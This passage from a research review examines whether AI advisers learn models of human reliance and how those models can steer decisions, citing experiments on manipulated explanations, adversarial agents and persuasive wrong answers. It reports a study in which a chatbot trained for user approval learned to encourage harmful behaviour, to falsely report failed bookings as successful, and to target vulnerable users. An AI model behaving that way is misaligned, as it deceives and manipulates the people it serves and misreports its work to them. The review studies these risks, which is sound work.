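The remaining requirement, competence at many goals, is weaker than it sounds because the proof by Richens and colleagues uses only a small set of either-or goals. For deterministic agents, Cifuentes simplifies these to goals with just two alternatives. In the lung-scan setting, one such goal might be to have the doctor either accept the advice five times in a row or reject it three times in a row. But there is no reason to expect an adviser trained only to produce correct diagnoses to be good at getting a doctor to reject sound advice three times in a row.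 Theorem 1 therefore doesn't cover such an adviser, however accurate the team is.

Related theorems don't settle whether steering reliance requires a model of people. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that agents able to adapt to a wide enough range of changes in their environment must have learned an approximate causal model of it. The proof excludes tasks in which the agent's decision affects the outcome by changing the environment, as a display does when it changes a doctor's mind. *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) allows such tasks, but its algorithm takes the direct effects of the agent's action as known. The researcher would therefore have to supply the doctor's response to a display, and the open question is whether the agent must learn that response.

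### Advisers that act only once

Most of the systems in the previous section give one recommendation per case and are scored on the decision that follows. Richens and colleagues have a separate result, Theorem 2, for agents that pursue only immediate outcomes, which they call myopic. It applies to an agent that is optimal for every goal that must come true right after its first action. Judging by such an agent's policy alone, each transition probability could be anything from 0 to 1.

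A myopic agent can act optimally with only a list of the best action for each state and each set of desired outcomes. Any such list is compatible with an environment in which all actions have the same effect, because every choice is then equally good. Each outcome's probability there is the same for every action but could have any value, so the list can't narrow it down.

Suppose a one-shot adviser shows display A rather than display B whenever the target decision is "clot". Doctors might accept the advice 55% of the time after A and 50% after B, or 95% of the time after A and 5% after B. The adviser would choose A in both cases, so we can infer from its choice that A works at least as well as B, but not how well either works.

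The difference would matter for a longer goal. Suppose the adviser can either show A once or show B up to twice, and succeeds if the doctor accepts at least once. Assume for simplicity that the second showing of B is as effective as the first. If the doctor accepts A 55% of the time and B 50% of the time, two showings of B succeed 75% of the time, so B is the better plan. If the rates are 95% and 5%, two showings of B succeed less than 10% of the time, and A is far better. A beats B on a single showing in both cases, so an adviser that had stored only that ranking could not tell which plan to follow.

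Penalties can expose it too. If using A carried a penalty equivalent to 10 percentage points of acceptance, an optimal adviser would still use A when the acceptance rates for A and B were 95% and 5%, but would switch to B when they were 55% and 50%. Theorem 2 doesn't cover such trade-offs, because its goals are either met or not.

The theorem also covers only what can be inferred from an adviser's behaviour. A one-shot adviser may contain more than it needs, as Vodrahalli and colleagues' system did while they were tuning it. Even the trial-and-error software stores an average score for each display, which is more than a ranking. Suppose that on scans where its calibrated internal estimate is a 70% chance of a clot, doctors who see "85%" are right 58% of the time. If the doctors have no information that the software lacks, the formula from the first section, 0.3 + 0.4*m*, implies that they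 answer "clot" 70% of the time. The software therefore contains a crude reliance model that nobody designed. Another learning method might store only a tendency to use each display, strengthened after good results, so there would be no such estimate to recover.

### A ranking is enough to steer

Theorem 2 therefore shows that the second step does not hold in general. A one-shot adviser need not contain a *predictive model* of people, meaning estimates of how likely they are to respond in each way. The first step still holds, because an adviser that has learned which displays work best has learned something about what influences people. But it may have learned only a *ranking of displays*, which orders them by their effect on a decision without estimating how large that effect is.

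For many purposes, it is enough to rank the displays by how likely each is to lead doctors to answer "clot". Someone can then choose the top display to get that answer more often, or the bottom one to make doctors miss clots. They need to know whether the change will affect five doctors in a hundred or ninety only to judge whether the effort is worthwhile or to plan a sequence of messages.

A policy trained for one target decision may contain even less than a ranking. Suppose the adviser always uses display A to get the answer "clot". If the only other display is B, then B is the one to use for the opposite answer, but if there are nine others, the adviser's choices don't reveal which is worst at getting "clot". Someone who wanted to misuse this adviser would have to run new trials or check whether it had kept its averages.

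### Which advisers come closer to Theorem 1

Two features move an adviser toward the conditions of Theorem 1: it acts over several steps, and its target decision varies.

| | One target decision | Many target decisions |
|---|---|---|
| **One step** | No predictive model required | No predictive model required (Theorem 2) |
| **Several steps** | Neither theorem settles it | Closest to Theorem 1 |

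The learned display function belongs in the top left. An alert system whose owner chose the desired answer case by case would be in the top right. It would need information about which display is best for each answer, but it still wouldn't need probabilities.

An adviser rewarded over many rounds for a single aim, such as getting patients to finish a course of medicine, belongs in the bottom left. It might learn a lot about how patients respond, or it might settle on one routine that works well enough. Theorem 1 doesn't apply because the goal never changes, and Theorem 2 doesn't apply because the goal isn't immediate.

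Differences between people are another reason an adviser might need a model of them. Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, study an agent that enters one of several environments without being told which. If two environments look the same at a crucial point but require different actions there, any agent that does nearly as well as possible in both must have something in its memory that distinguishes them. For example, two doctors might have the same age and training, but one follows confident advice and the other discounts it. An adviser that has to do well with both must keep track of how each has responded. If a single display works well for both doctors, the result doesn't apply, and one display function for everybody may be enough.

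Yamin and colleagues illustrated this with a simulated corridor that ends in a fork. In half of the episodes, the controls for up and down were secretly swapped. An agent without memory reached the correct end 19% of the time, while agents with memory reached it 75% to 88% of the time. When the agents first arrived at the fork, their internal states did not show whether the controls were swapped. After the agents with memory had tried one branch and come back, a simple classifier applied to their memory identified whether the controls were swapped with at least 97% accuracy.

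These agents learned by trial and error from reward, without the built-in planning model that Richens and colleagues gave theirs, so the experiment is better evidence that models can arise without being built in. Yamin and colleagues trained a second network to predict the next state from the agent's memory and its action. For one type of agent, this network was wrong about 17% of moves at the fork, compared with 46% for always guessing the most common result. For the agent without memory, it did no better than that guess. Yamin and colleagues also prove that if an agent's memory is good enough to predict how well each action would serve a sufficiently varied set of goals, one can recover from that memory an approximate model of how the environment responds.

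A conversational system that receives a different persuasive goal from each client comes closest to meeting the conditions of Theorem 1. The language model that Akbulut and colleagues gave hidden goals is a modest example, because it acted over several turns and its target varied. Nobody knows whether it met the theorem's standard of competence, because *δ* compares an agent with the best possible one, and it is unknown how persuasive the best possible adviser would be. The extraction procedure would also be hard to run on real people, since each attempt at persuasion may change how the person responds to the next.

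## One reliance model used for helpful and harmful ends

Suppose a system has a reliance model that consists of just two predictions. In this invented example, every case has two possible answers, and the system can show its advice with high or low confidence.

| Display | Person accepts the advice | Person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| High confidence | 80% | 20% |
| Low confidence | 40% | 60% |

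The advice is right 75% of the time, and the system can identify when it is right. Such a system could correct its wrong advice, but keeping the advice fixed isolates the effect of the display. If the system shows high confidence when the advice is right and low confidence when it is wrong, team accuracy is 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 60%, or 75%. If it does the reverse, team accuracy is 0.75 × 40% + 0.25 × 20%, or 35%. Both calculations use the same table of responses and differ only in the target decision, which is the right answer in the first and the wrong answer in the second.

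Part of this 40-point gap comes from the system knowing when its advice is right, rather than from knowing the person. If it couldn't tell, it would have to show the same confidence in every case, and team accuracy would be 65% with high confidence and 45% with low confidence.

The critics' third and fourth steps hold here only because the table is assumed to be complete and accurate. The same table can be used for either target decision, and choosing a good objective doesn't change the table. Real reliance models are incomplete and not fully accurate, so it takes experiments to find out whether one model can be used for opposite targets.

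### Altering explanations for better and worse decisions

Zhuoyan Li and Ming Yin ran such an experiment in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*. They altered the explanation shown beside the recommendation but not the recommendation itself. Each explanation scored every feature of the case by how strongly it counted towards one answer or the other. For example, if the question was whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, long working hours might count in favour and a low level of education against.

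In four tasks, participants judged whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, whether a text was biased, and whether a text was toxic. Li and Yin fit the reliance models to decisions from 272 people, who each judged 15 cases while seeing an AI's recommendation and explanation. Some explanations came from LIME and SHAP, two standard methods of scoring features. Others were LIME or SHAP explanations with some scores randomly removed or exaggerated, which showed how people react to unusual explanations.

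For each task, a small neural network learned to predict a person's decision from the case, the recommendation and the explanation. The four networks predicted between 65% and 79% of decisions correctly on data not used to fit them. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time, and always predicting that people follow the AI might do considerably better, so the models are not especially accurate.

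Li and Yin then picked a target decision for every case. A search procedure started from random scores and adjusted them step by step until the network gave the target decision a high probability or the search reached its step limit. A penalty discouraged explanations whose scores added up to the opposite of the AI's recommendation. The procedure was the same for helpful and harmful targets and required no access to the AI that gave the advice.

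The harmful targets were meant to make people's decisions unfair, and they depended only on which group a case belonged to:

- high income for men and low income for women;
- "will reoffend" for Black defendants and "will not reoffend" for white defendants;
- "biased" for texts that leaned Democratic and "not biased" for texts that leaned Republican;
- "toxic" for texts aimed at white people and "not toxic" for texts aimed at Black people.

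The helpful target was meant to be the right answer, but a real adviser does not know it. Li and Yin therefore used an existing method to combine the AI's recommendation with people's independent judgments. The combined answer was generally more accurate than either one alone.

The tests had about 1,190 new participants, and each saw only one kind of explanation: LIME, SHAP, explanations altered for the helpful target, or explanations altered for the harmful target. The comparisons below use the participants who saw LIME or SHAP as the baseline.

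| Task | People in the fitting data | Accuracy of the reliance model | Helpful target: people's accuracy | Harmful target: fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 78 | 74% | Higher | Worse on false positives (*p* < 0.05) |
| Reoffending | 80 | 79% | Higher | Worse on false positives (*p* < 0.05) |
| Biased text | 72 | 65% | Higher | Worse on false negatives (*p* < 0.01) |
| Toxic text | 42 | 76% | No significant change | Worse on false positives (*p* < 0.1) |

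Fairness here means that people make errors about both groups at similar rates. In the reoffending task, a false positive is a defendant whom the participant expected to reoffend but who did not. Decisions are unfair by this measure if participants make this error at a higher rate for Black defendants than for white ones. In the third task, a false negative is a biased text that the participant judged unbiased.

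The same reliance models worked for both helpful and harmful ends in three of the four tasks. In the toxicity task, people who saw ordinary explanations were already right more than 80% of the time, which left little room for improvement, and the loss of fairness was only marginally significant.

The evidence of harm is a little weaker than it appears in the table. Two measures of fairness across four tasks gave eight comparisons, and only three were significant at the 5% level. But even the least accurate of the four models, the one for biased text, was good enough to be used both to improve people's accuracy and to make their decisions less fair. This fits the earlier point that steering requires only a rough idea of which displays work better than others.

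### Whether people noticed

Participants then rated the explanations from 1 to 5 on qualities such as usefulness, transparency and how much the explanations would make them trust the AI. People who saw altered explanations generally gave about the same ratings as people who saw LIME or SHAP. The clearest exception was the toxicity task, where people trusted the AI less with the harmful explanations than with LIME (*p* < 0.01).

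Li and Yin conclude that people generally fail to detect anything abnormal in the altered explanations. This goes somewhat further than the ratings support, because participants had no other explanations to compare theirs with and the survey didn't ask whether anything looked wrong. A safer conclusion is that the altered explanations did not usually put people off.

The altered explanations also did not obviously conflict with the advice. Li and Yin measured the correlation between the total of an explanation's scores and the AI's recommendation. In the income task, it was 0.57 for the harmful explanations, 0.41 for LIME and 0.88 for SHAP. A user who checked whether the explanation supported the recommendation would have had more reason to suspect LIME than the harmful explanations.

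### Opponents trained on simulated people

An explanation is a single message about a single case. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, published in the journal *PNAS*, studied steering over many rounds. Their method has three stages:

1. Record people doing a task under ordinary conditions, and fit a recurrent neural network to their choices. A recurrent network has an internal state that it updates after every round, so its predictions can depend on what has happened so far.
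2. Freeze this simulated person and train a second system against it by reinforcement learning. The second system controls part of the task, such as when rewards appear, and earns a reward of its own whenever the simulated person does what its designers want.
3. Let the second system loose on new people.

The second system practices on a simulated person because it needs far more practice than real people could provide. Dezfouli and colleagues call this system an adversary, but point out that the same method can be used for cooperative ends.

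In their choice task, people repeatedly picked one of two squares and learned whether they had won a small reward. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would give a reward, aiming to make people prefer a target square. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over 100 rounds, so it could not simply reward the target square more often. It tended to reward the target square early on. Once people had settled on that square, it assigned the other square's rewards to rounds when they were unlikely to pick it.

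Dezfouli and colleagues fitted the simulated person to data from 484 people and tested the adversary on 157 others. Those 157 people chose the target square 70% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if equal numbers of rewards led to equal preferences (*p* < 0.001). The simulated person had chosen it 76.4% of the time.

The response-inhibition task required people to press a key when they saw a common symbol and hold back when they saw a rare one. The adversary chose when the rare symbols appeared in the sequence of 350, and it put more of them towards the end, where people in the earlier data had made more mistakes. The 139 people who faced it made an average of 11.7 errors, compared with 9.5 when the order was random (*p* < 0.001). The effect is modest, but the adversary could not change the number of rare symbols and received no information about how each person was doing.

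### Profit and fairness from the same simulated person

The third experiment most closely matches the critics' argument because it kept the model of people fixed and changed the objective. In the trust game, an investor receives 20 units in each of ten rounds and can send any number of them to a partner. The amount sent triples, and the partner decides how much to send back. People played the investor, and the learned system played the partner.

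Dezfouli and colleagues fitted one simulated investor to 232 people whose partner had repaid them at random. They then trained two partners against it, one to earn as much as possible for itself over the ten rounds and the other to make the two players' total earnings equal.

Both partners achieved their goals with new people. The profit-seeking partner, which played 209 people, earned more than the fairness-seeking or random partner. The fairness-seeking partner, which played 155, ended with a smaller gap between the players' earnings than the other two did (*p* < 0.001 for both results).

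Both the fairness-seeking partner and the profit-seeking one needed the investor to trust them with a reasonable amount. If the investor sends 10 units, the partner receives 30 and can return 10, leaving each player with 20. But if the investor sends only 4, the investor still has 16 and the partner has 12, so the round is unequal even if the partner returns nothing. Both partners learned to respond to low investments in the early rounds with generous repayments, so early generosity was a poor indication of a partner's goal. Later, the fairness-seeking partner repaid in proportion to what it received, while the profit-seeking one cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round.

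According to the supplement by Dezfouli and colleagues, the simulated investor had only three recurrent cells, the units that carry information from one round to the next. At least in a game this simple, a small model of people can serve both helpful and harmful ends.

These games were played for small sums. The system controlled rewards, symbols and repayments, and nobody received advice, so the games support the third step more for models of human choice in general than for reliance models. In a news release from CSIRO (2021), the Australian science agency behind the work, Dezfouli described the research as "theoretical" but its implications as "potentially quite staggering".

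There is also a technical problem. The simulated people were based on ordinary play, but an adversary may push people into situations that ordinary play rarely produces, so the simulation's predictions are least reliable where the adversary needs them. Dezfouli and colleagues kept their networks small partly for this reason. Anyone who tried to misuse a reliance model fitted only to helpful displays would face the same problem. Li and Yin reduced it by including randomly altered explanations in their fitting data, which a company with a working product might be reluctant to do.

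### Steering without a fitted model

The 70% result in the choice task does not show that a learned model of people was necessary. The task came from a contest that Dan and Loewenstein launched in *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (2019) to find out whether general psychological principles or quantitative models are better at influencing choices. The organizers tested the entries on 3,521 people.

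The winning entry, described in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025), was a rule written by hand and based on the idea that people like regularity. It rewarded the target option at predictable, slowly lengthening intervals and broke off the pattern if the person tried the other option. People chose the target 69.8% of the time, almost the same rate as with the adversary that had learned from 484 people.

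The preference cost them money. Among people who faced this rule, those who divided their choices fairly evenly won 28 rewards on average, while the rest won 24.6.

This result supports the critics' claim that knowledge about what moves people is dual use, since the same rule can favour either option. But it also weakens their case, because it means that a learned model may add little to what a psychologist could write down, and that restricting access to such models would not remove the danger. The learned approach does have the advantage that it can be applied to a new task or aim without a new psychological insight. Dezfouli and colleagues used it for three quite different tasks, and knowing that people like patterns is of no obvious help in making a trust game fair.

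### Persuasive explanations for wrong answers

A written explanation can also be used for helpful or harmful ends, and producing one doesn't require a fitted reliance model. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) had a language model explain right and wrong answers to questions from fields such as medicine, law and mathematics, with the same instructions about style and reasoning for both. Each of 205 participants saw 10 right answers and 30 wrong ones, and rated their trust in each from 1 to 7.

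In about 65% of cases, people said they based their rating on the explanation. In those cases, average trust was 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones, a difference that was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.253). When people said they relied on what they already knew, average trust was 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones.

Across all the ratings, people trusted wrong answers roughly 0.4 points less than right ones. Fan and colleagues emphasize the first comparison, and their summary gives the impression that people in general trusted the two almost equally. That comparison may also leave out many of the people who caught a mistake, because they would tend to say that they had relied on their own knowledge. Before the experiment began, the researchers also removed the explanations that seemed least trustworthy.

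The experiment measured the trust people reported, so it doesn't show how many would have made a wrong decision. It is relevant to the third step because the language model only had to be given the answer to defend. Among people who went by the explanation, it defended wrong answers about as convincingly as right ones.

### What the swap proves

Together, these experiments are good evidence for the third step. Changing the target also took little extra work. Li and Yin reran a search, and Dezfouli and colleagues trained a second partner against the investor they had already simulated. Neither team needed more data from people to change the target, though both collected some afterwards to test the results.

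People can misuse a reliance model that someone else developed. In *Learning to Lie*, Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025) adapted a model from ordinary research on trust in AI, and an assistant that used it lowered the scores of three-person teams in a trivia game. Reliance models can also be misused to turn people away from good advice. In *Strategic Adversarial Attacks in AI-assisted Decision Making*, Lu, Li and colleagues modelled people's trust in order to reduce their reliance on an adviser that was usually right.

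Harmful targets are in one respect easier to define than helpful ones. To raise team accuracy, a system must predict how people will respond to its advice and when that advice is likely to be right. Li and Yin had to compare several methods before they had a usable helpful target, but their harmful targets required only a person's sex or race, or the political leaning or intended victim of a text. Someone who wants every customer to buy a product, or every claimant to give up, does not need to know the right answer in any individual case.

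The case for the fourth step is weaker. In all of these experiments that used a fitted model, the model learned to predict people before researchers gave it an objective, so even a good objective could not have changed what it learned. The objective may affect what a system learns if the system learns directly from the accuracy of people's decisions, like the trial-and-error software in the previous section.

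Someone who obtained only the two numbers in Vodrahalli and colleagues' final display function could still make the adviser look more or less sure, but would lack most of what the system had learned about people.

The researchers chose every target, helpful or harmful, and no experiment showed a system changing the one it was given. In the first section's terms, this is evidence of a competence that whoever sets the target can use. Evidence of a harmful disposition might be an adviser that steered people towards some other decision even though its developers had trained it for accuracy.

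### Three routes to harm

If the danger lies in who sets the target, it makes a difference how a bad target gets there.

An outsider could steal the reliance model, or steal the records of how people responded to advice and fit a new model to them. Li and Yin stress the importance of keeping such records secure. For simple tasks, theft would gain an outsider little, because anyone could collect similar data. Li and Yin paid each participant at most $2.20, so their fitting data cost less than $600 in participant payments. Records of how the radiologists at a particular hospital respond to lung-scan software would be much harder to replace, and more useful for targeting those radiologists. The thief would still need a way to change what the radiologists see on the screen, or to reach them through another product.

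The company that runs the adviser could change the adviser's objective. It already has the model, the interface and the users' attention, so it needs only a motive. Practice Fusion had one, although its software did not involve a learned model of people. The company sold electronic health records software that showed doctors alerts about their patients' care. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*, Practice Fusion admitted in 2020 that it had taken kickbacks from a major opioid company in exchange for using the software to influence prescriptions. It had asked for nearly $1 million to create an alert that would lead doctors to prescribe more extended-release opioids, and the opioid company's marketing department helped design the alert.

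The civil part of the settlement covered thirteen other arrangements with drug companies. The U.S. Department of Justice alleged that drug companies had helped choose the guidelines behind alerts and the criteria for showing them, and had sometimes drafted the wording. These remain allegations, except for what Practice Fusion admitted in the criminal case.

To doctors, the tool seemed to serve the same purpose as before, because the alerts still appeared during the appointment and still looked like medical guidance. With a reliance model, the company could also have predicted which wording would work on which doctor.

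Harm can also occur without theft or bad faith, when developers choose the wrong objective from the start. Suppose the developers of the adviser in the opening example can't wait weeks to learn which answers were right, so they reward it whenever a person accepts its advice. The policy that earns the most reward is to show high confidence every time, which gives a team accuracy of 65%. If the old version always showed low confidence, accuracy has risen by 20 percentage points, and the developers may well be pleased. They would have no obvious sign that the same reliance model could have produced 75%, or that a quarter of the confident advice is wrong.

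A milder version of this problem affects even Li and Yin's helpful target. The combined answer was more accurate than the AI or people alone, but when it was wrong, the procedure looked for the explanation most likely to lead people to the mistake.

Each route calls for a different safeguard. Good security protects the model and the data from outsiders, but not from the company that owns them. To guard against misuse by the operator, Practice Fusion's agreement with prosecutors required an independent organization to approve every sponsored alert before doctors could see it. Such a reviewer might still approve an objective that sounds reasonable, like getting doctors to accept more of an accurate system's advice. Finding the flaw in that objective requires comparing the doctors' final decisions with what later turned out to be true.

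## Learning which people can be moved, and when

Li and Yin's reliance models were the same for everybody. A system that accounts for differences between people can sometimes score higher. In an invented example, an adviser disagrees with people about a series of two-choice questions and can show its advice with moderate or high confidence. Half the people respond well to high confidence, and the other half find it pushy.

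| | Follow the advice at moderate confidence | Follow the advice at high confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 40% | 80% |
| Group B | 40% | 20% |
| Average | 40% | 50% |

An adviser that has only the averages will show everyone high confidence, and people will follow it 50% of the time. If it can tell the groups apart, it will show high confidence only to group A, and people will follow it 60% of the time. If the adviser is right in 70% of these disagreements, and people follow right and wrong advice equally often, team accuracy rises from 50% to 54%.

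The gain depends on the two groups needing different displays, as real groups can. Cau and Spano (2025) found that when an AI was wrong and unsure, explanations of its individual predictions reduced overreliance among people with a low *need for cognition* (enjoyment of effortful thinking) but increased it among people with a high need for cognition. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) reviews earlier research which found that people who overestimated their own performance relied too little on an accurate AI, and that financial literacy predicts how people respond to automated investment advice.

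The same arithmetic applies if A and B are one person at different moments. In Takayanagi and colleagues' experiment, people switched to the AI's answer nearly twice as often when they felt unsure. Time pressure can also matter. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) had people choose medicines for imaginary aliens by solving logic puzzles. People overrelied more when the AI's recommendation appeared before they had answered than they did with other forms of help, but only under time pressure.

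### Where the score comes from

A *truth-based reward* depends on whether the person's final decision is correct, so computing it requires knowing the right answer. Training sets usually include the answer, but once a system is in use, the answer may arrive late or never. For instance, a bank that rejects a loan application never learns whether the applicant would have repaid.

Operators may therefore use a *reaction-based reward*, which depends only on how people respond.

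| Substitute for the truth | What the operator records | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Whether people accept the advice | Advice that people find hard to reject |
| Approval | Ratings, such as a thumbs up | Advice that pleases people when they rate it |
| Continued use | Time spent, or return visits | Whatever keeps people using the product |

*Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) notes that researchers often measure reliance by how often people accept a system's suggestions, although there is no accepted standard for how often they should. Raees and Papangelis favour defining appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. An acceptance rate can't show whether people have this ability.

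In the two-group example, rewarding agreement and rewarding the truth lead to the same policy, because the adviser is usually right. Suppose instead that on some harder questions it is right in only 40% of disagreements. Rewarding agreement still leads to high confidence for group A and moderate confidence for group B. People follow 60% of the advice, and team accuracy is 48%. Rewarding the truth leads to the reverse, so people follow 30% of the advice, and team accuracy is 54%. Both policies require knowing which group each person belongs to.

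Some systems are already trained at large scale with rewards for continued use. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a video recommender that learns from its users' behaviour. In a live test, this method raised watch time by 0.610%, compared with 0.537% for training against a learned model of what users like. The developers argue that direct feedback reduces the risk that the recommender will exploit errors in such a model. However, the recommender can still score higher by changing what users do, whether or not the change benefits them. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), a paper on robots, warns that designers who aim for engagement, acceptance or compliance implicitly put influence ahead of users' reflection.

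### A chatbot trained for approval

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when a chatbot is rewarded for approval. The chatbot was initially Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model with safety training. In each round, it talked to simulated users, played by other language models, which rated its replies from 1 to 10. The researchers labelled the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations good and the worst-rated sixteenth bad. They then trained the chatbot on these examples with a version of Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, a method that learns from such labels, before starting the next round.

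There were four settings:

- In therapy-style conversations, users described an urge to do something harmful, such as gambling or taking drugs, and liked to hear encouragement.
- In booking conversations, the booking tool always failed, but users could not see this and disliked hearing about errors.
- In advice conversations, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, and the simulation gave them a good experience if they did.
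- In political conversations, users liked to hear agreement.

Within a few rounds, the chatbot was encouraging harmful urges and claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. It also learned to leave out the drawbacks of harmful actions and to agree with extreme political views.

In those runs, every user rewarded bad behaviour. Williams and colleagues then made the therapy setting more realistic by mixing "gameable" users, who gave good ratings to harmful encouragement, with users who did not. The chatbot also saw background notes that described gameable users as gullible or dependent on it, and other users as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving the others appropriate advice.

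Even such a small group can matter, as an invented example shows. Suppose gameable users rate encouragement 9 and honest advice 5, while other users rate encouragement 2 and honest advice 8. If 2% of users are gameable, giving everyone honest advice averages 7.94, and giving everyone encouragement averages 2.14. Encouraging only the gameable users averages 8.02, the highest possible score. The operator would see only a 0.08-point improvement over honest advice for everyone and might not know what caused it.

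The chatbot learned to target gameable users even when they were not described as gullible. In one variation, half of the users were gameable, and the only difference in the notes was that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The chatbot learned to target the users who liked red faster than it had learned to target users described as gullible. In another variation, the opening information was identical for both kinds of user, so the chatbot could tell them apart only from their responses in conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with others.

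These mistakes are to be expected from a system that maximizes ratings under uncertainty. With the invented ratings above, encouragement gets a higher expected rating whenever the chance that a user is gameable is above 60%, so the policy that maximizes ratings would sometimes harm people who were not gameable.

Attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples did little to reduce harm in the therapy setting, even when they made up to 75% of the training data. But it improved the chatbot's scores on standard tests for flattery and toxicity, which could give developers false confidence. Using another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data often helped more. In the booking setting, this filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead, such as by raising doubts about the weather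 in New York.

The experiment is good evidence that approval can reward a system for finding vulnerable people, but it doesn't show how often this happens in practice. Williams and colleagues chose how the simulated users would react, and they acknowledge that parts of the settings were unrealistic. They also found harmful behaviour in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, but all of these are far weaker than current models. A stronger model might be better at identifying vulnerable users, or its safety training might be more robust.

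Williams and colleagues cite evidence from real people in a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues, which found that training on human feedback can make a model better at convincing evaluators that wrong answers are right. But a model usually knows nothing about the particular evaluator who will rate it, so the study supports the general claim that rewarding approval is dangerous more than it supports the finding about targeting.

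### Choosing the kind of help

Systems with a truth-based reward can also learn when to treat people differently. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained a system to choose what kind of help to give. They first recorded 142 people choosing between exercise plans for fictional clients. An expert had determined which plan was better. For each question, people received one of four kinds of help:

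- no help;
- an explanation without a recommendation;
- a recommendation with an explanation;
- a button that revealed the recommendation and explanation.

The system sorted situations into 64 types, based on the person's need for cognition, initial knowledge and record on similar questions, as well as the kind of question and whether the AI was right. It then estimated how well each kind of help worked in each type of situation. The reward was

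(1 − *λ*)*p* + *λd*

where *p* is 1 if the person's current answer is right and *d* is 1 if the person later answers a related question correctly without help. Setting *λ* to 0 rewards accuracy now, and setting it to 1 rewards learning.

Buçinca and colleagues tested the resulting policies on 316 people and then on another 964. In both experiments, people with the accuracy policy made better decisions than people who always saw a recommendation and explanation. In the second experiment, people with a low need for cognition were right 77% of the time with an AI that was right 73% of the time. Learning was harder to improve. People with a low need for cognition learned more with the learning policy than with the accuracy policy in the first experiment, but not in the second.

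The accuracy policy worked largely by withholding help when the AI was wrong. For people with a low need for cognition, it sometimes chose the button instead of no help. Buçinca and colleagues found that these people had pressed the button only 21% of the time, compared with 52% for people with a high need for cognition, so offering it to them was much like offering no help. The system had learned this difference without the researchers specifying it.

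This difference did not matter much for accuracy, though. The accuracy policies for the two groups did not differ significantly (*p* = 0.10), whereas the learning policies did (*p* = 0.002). Whether the AI was right at that moment mattered more for accuracy. Buçinca and colleagues gave the system this information, which they acknowledge is unrealistic because a real adviser would have only an uncertain estimate.

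The experiment also helps answer whether a good objective limits what a system learns when it learns directly from the accuracy of people's decisions, which the previous section left open. The accuracy version stored an estimate of accuracy for each of the four kinds of help in each of the 64 types of situation, or 256 estimates in all. The helpful policy chooses the kind of help with the highest estimate for each type of situation, but someone with the same estimates could choose the lowest, which is the help most likely to leave people with a wrong answer. The system could estimate the effects of harmful help because the original participants had received different kinds of help largely at random, including wrong recommendations. Someone who obtained the final policy without the estimates would have only the best choice for each type of situation.

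### Learning influence from ordinary records

A system may be able to learn to influence people even if its training data contains no examples of successful influence. In *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023) recorded pairs of people playing a simplified version of *Overcooked*, a video game in which players cook and deliver soup together. They then trained an agent for a version that gave double points for soup delivered by its human partner.

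Some players in the recordings had put plates down on a counter, and others had picked up plates that happened to be nearby, but no one had deliberately passed a plate to a partner to get them to serve the soup. The agent combined these behaviors and learned to leave a plate near its partner, who would then serve the soup. In tests with ten people, it scored higher than agents that imitated the recorded players.

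In a second experiment, the agent inferred its partner's current plan from their recent moves. When tomato soup was worth more, the agent blocked the partner's path to the onions until the partner seemed to be going for tomatoes. This agent did better than one that received the same history but wasn't separately trained to represent the partner's plan. When the partner was a program that always chose onions, all the agents scored about the same, which suggests the advantage came from influencing people.

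A system with records of only helpful displays would have little data on misleading ones. Hong and colleagues' results suggest that this gap may protect people less than it appears to, if the records contain parts of a misleading strategy. The researchers call influence "a double-edged sword" because an agent with the wrong objective could make people perform worse. Still, blocking someone's way to the onions is very different from changing what they believe, and an adviser's records might not contain such useful parts.

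### Withholding advice to keep people's attention

Even if only correct decisions count, an adviser may have reason to track how receptive people are. In *When not to help*, Steyvers and Mayer (2025) model a user who starts to ignore an adviser after too much unnecessary advice. The adviser is never wrong, and the user follows its advice with probability *θ*. Without help, the user is always right in familiar situations and right 30% of the time in unfamiliar ones. Each piece of unnecessary advice multiplies *θ* by 0.7, while advice that prevents a mistake closes 30% of the gap between *θ* and 1.

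Suppose *θ* starts at 0.9. If the adviser then gives advice in an unfamiliar situation, the user has a 93% chance of being right. After three pieces of unnecessary advice, *θ* falls to about 0.31 and that chance falls to 52%. The adviser can't observe *θ* directly, so it estimates *θ* from the situation and the user's past decisions, and plans ahead.

In a simulation of 100 decisions, users were right 91% of the time with the planning adviser, 85% with constant advice and 77% with none. The planning adviser stayed silent in familiar situations. It lost its advantage when users were right only 80% of the time in those situations, because constant advice was then best.

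These results use no human data, so the rules for how *θ* changes are assumptions. One assumption is that users become more receptive after making a mistake without advice. If that is true of real people, an adviser that planned far enough ahead could sometimes benefit from letting someone fail. The planning adviser did not need to do this to get its advantage, but a system rewarded for later sales might gain from it.

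### Whether a truth-based reward finds gullible people

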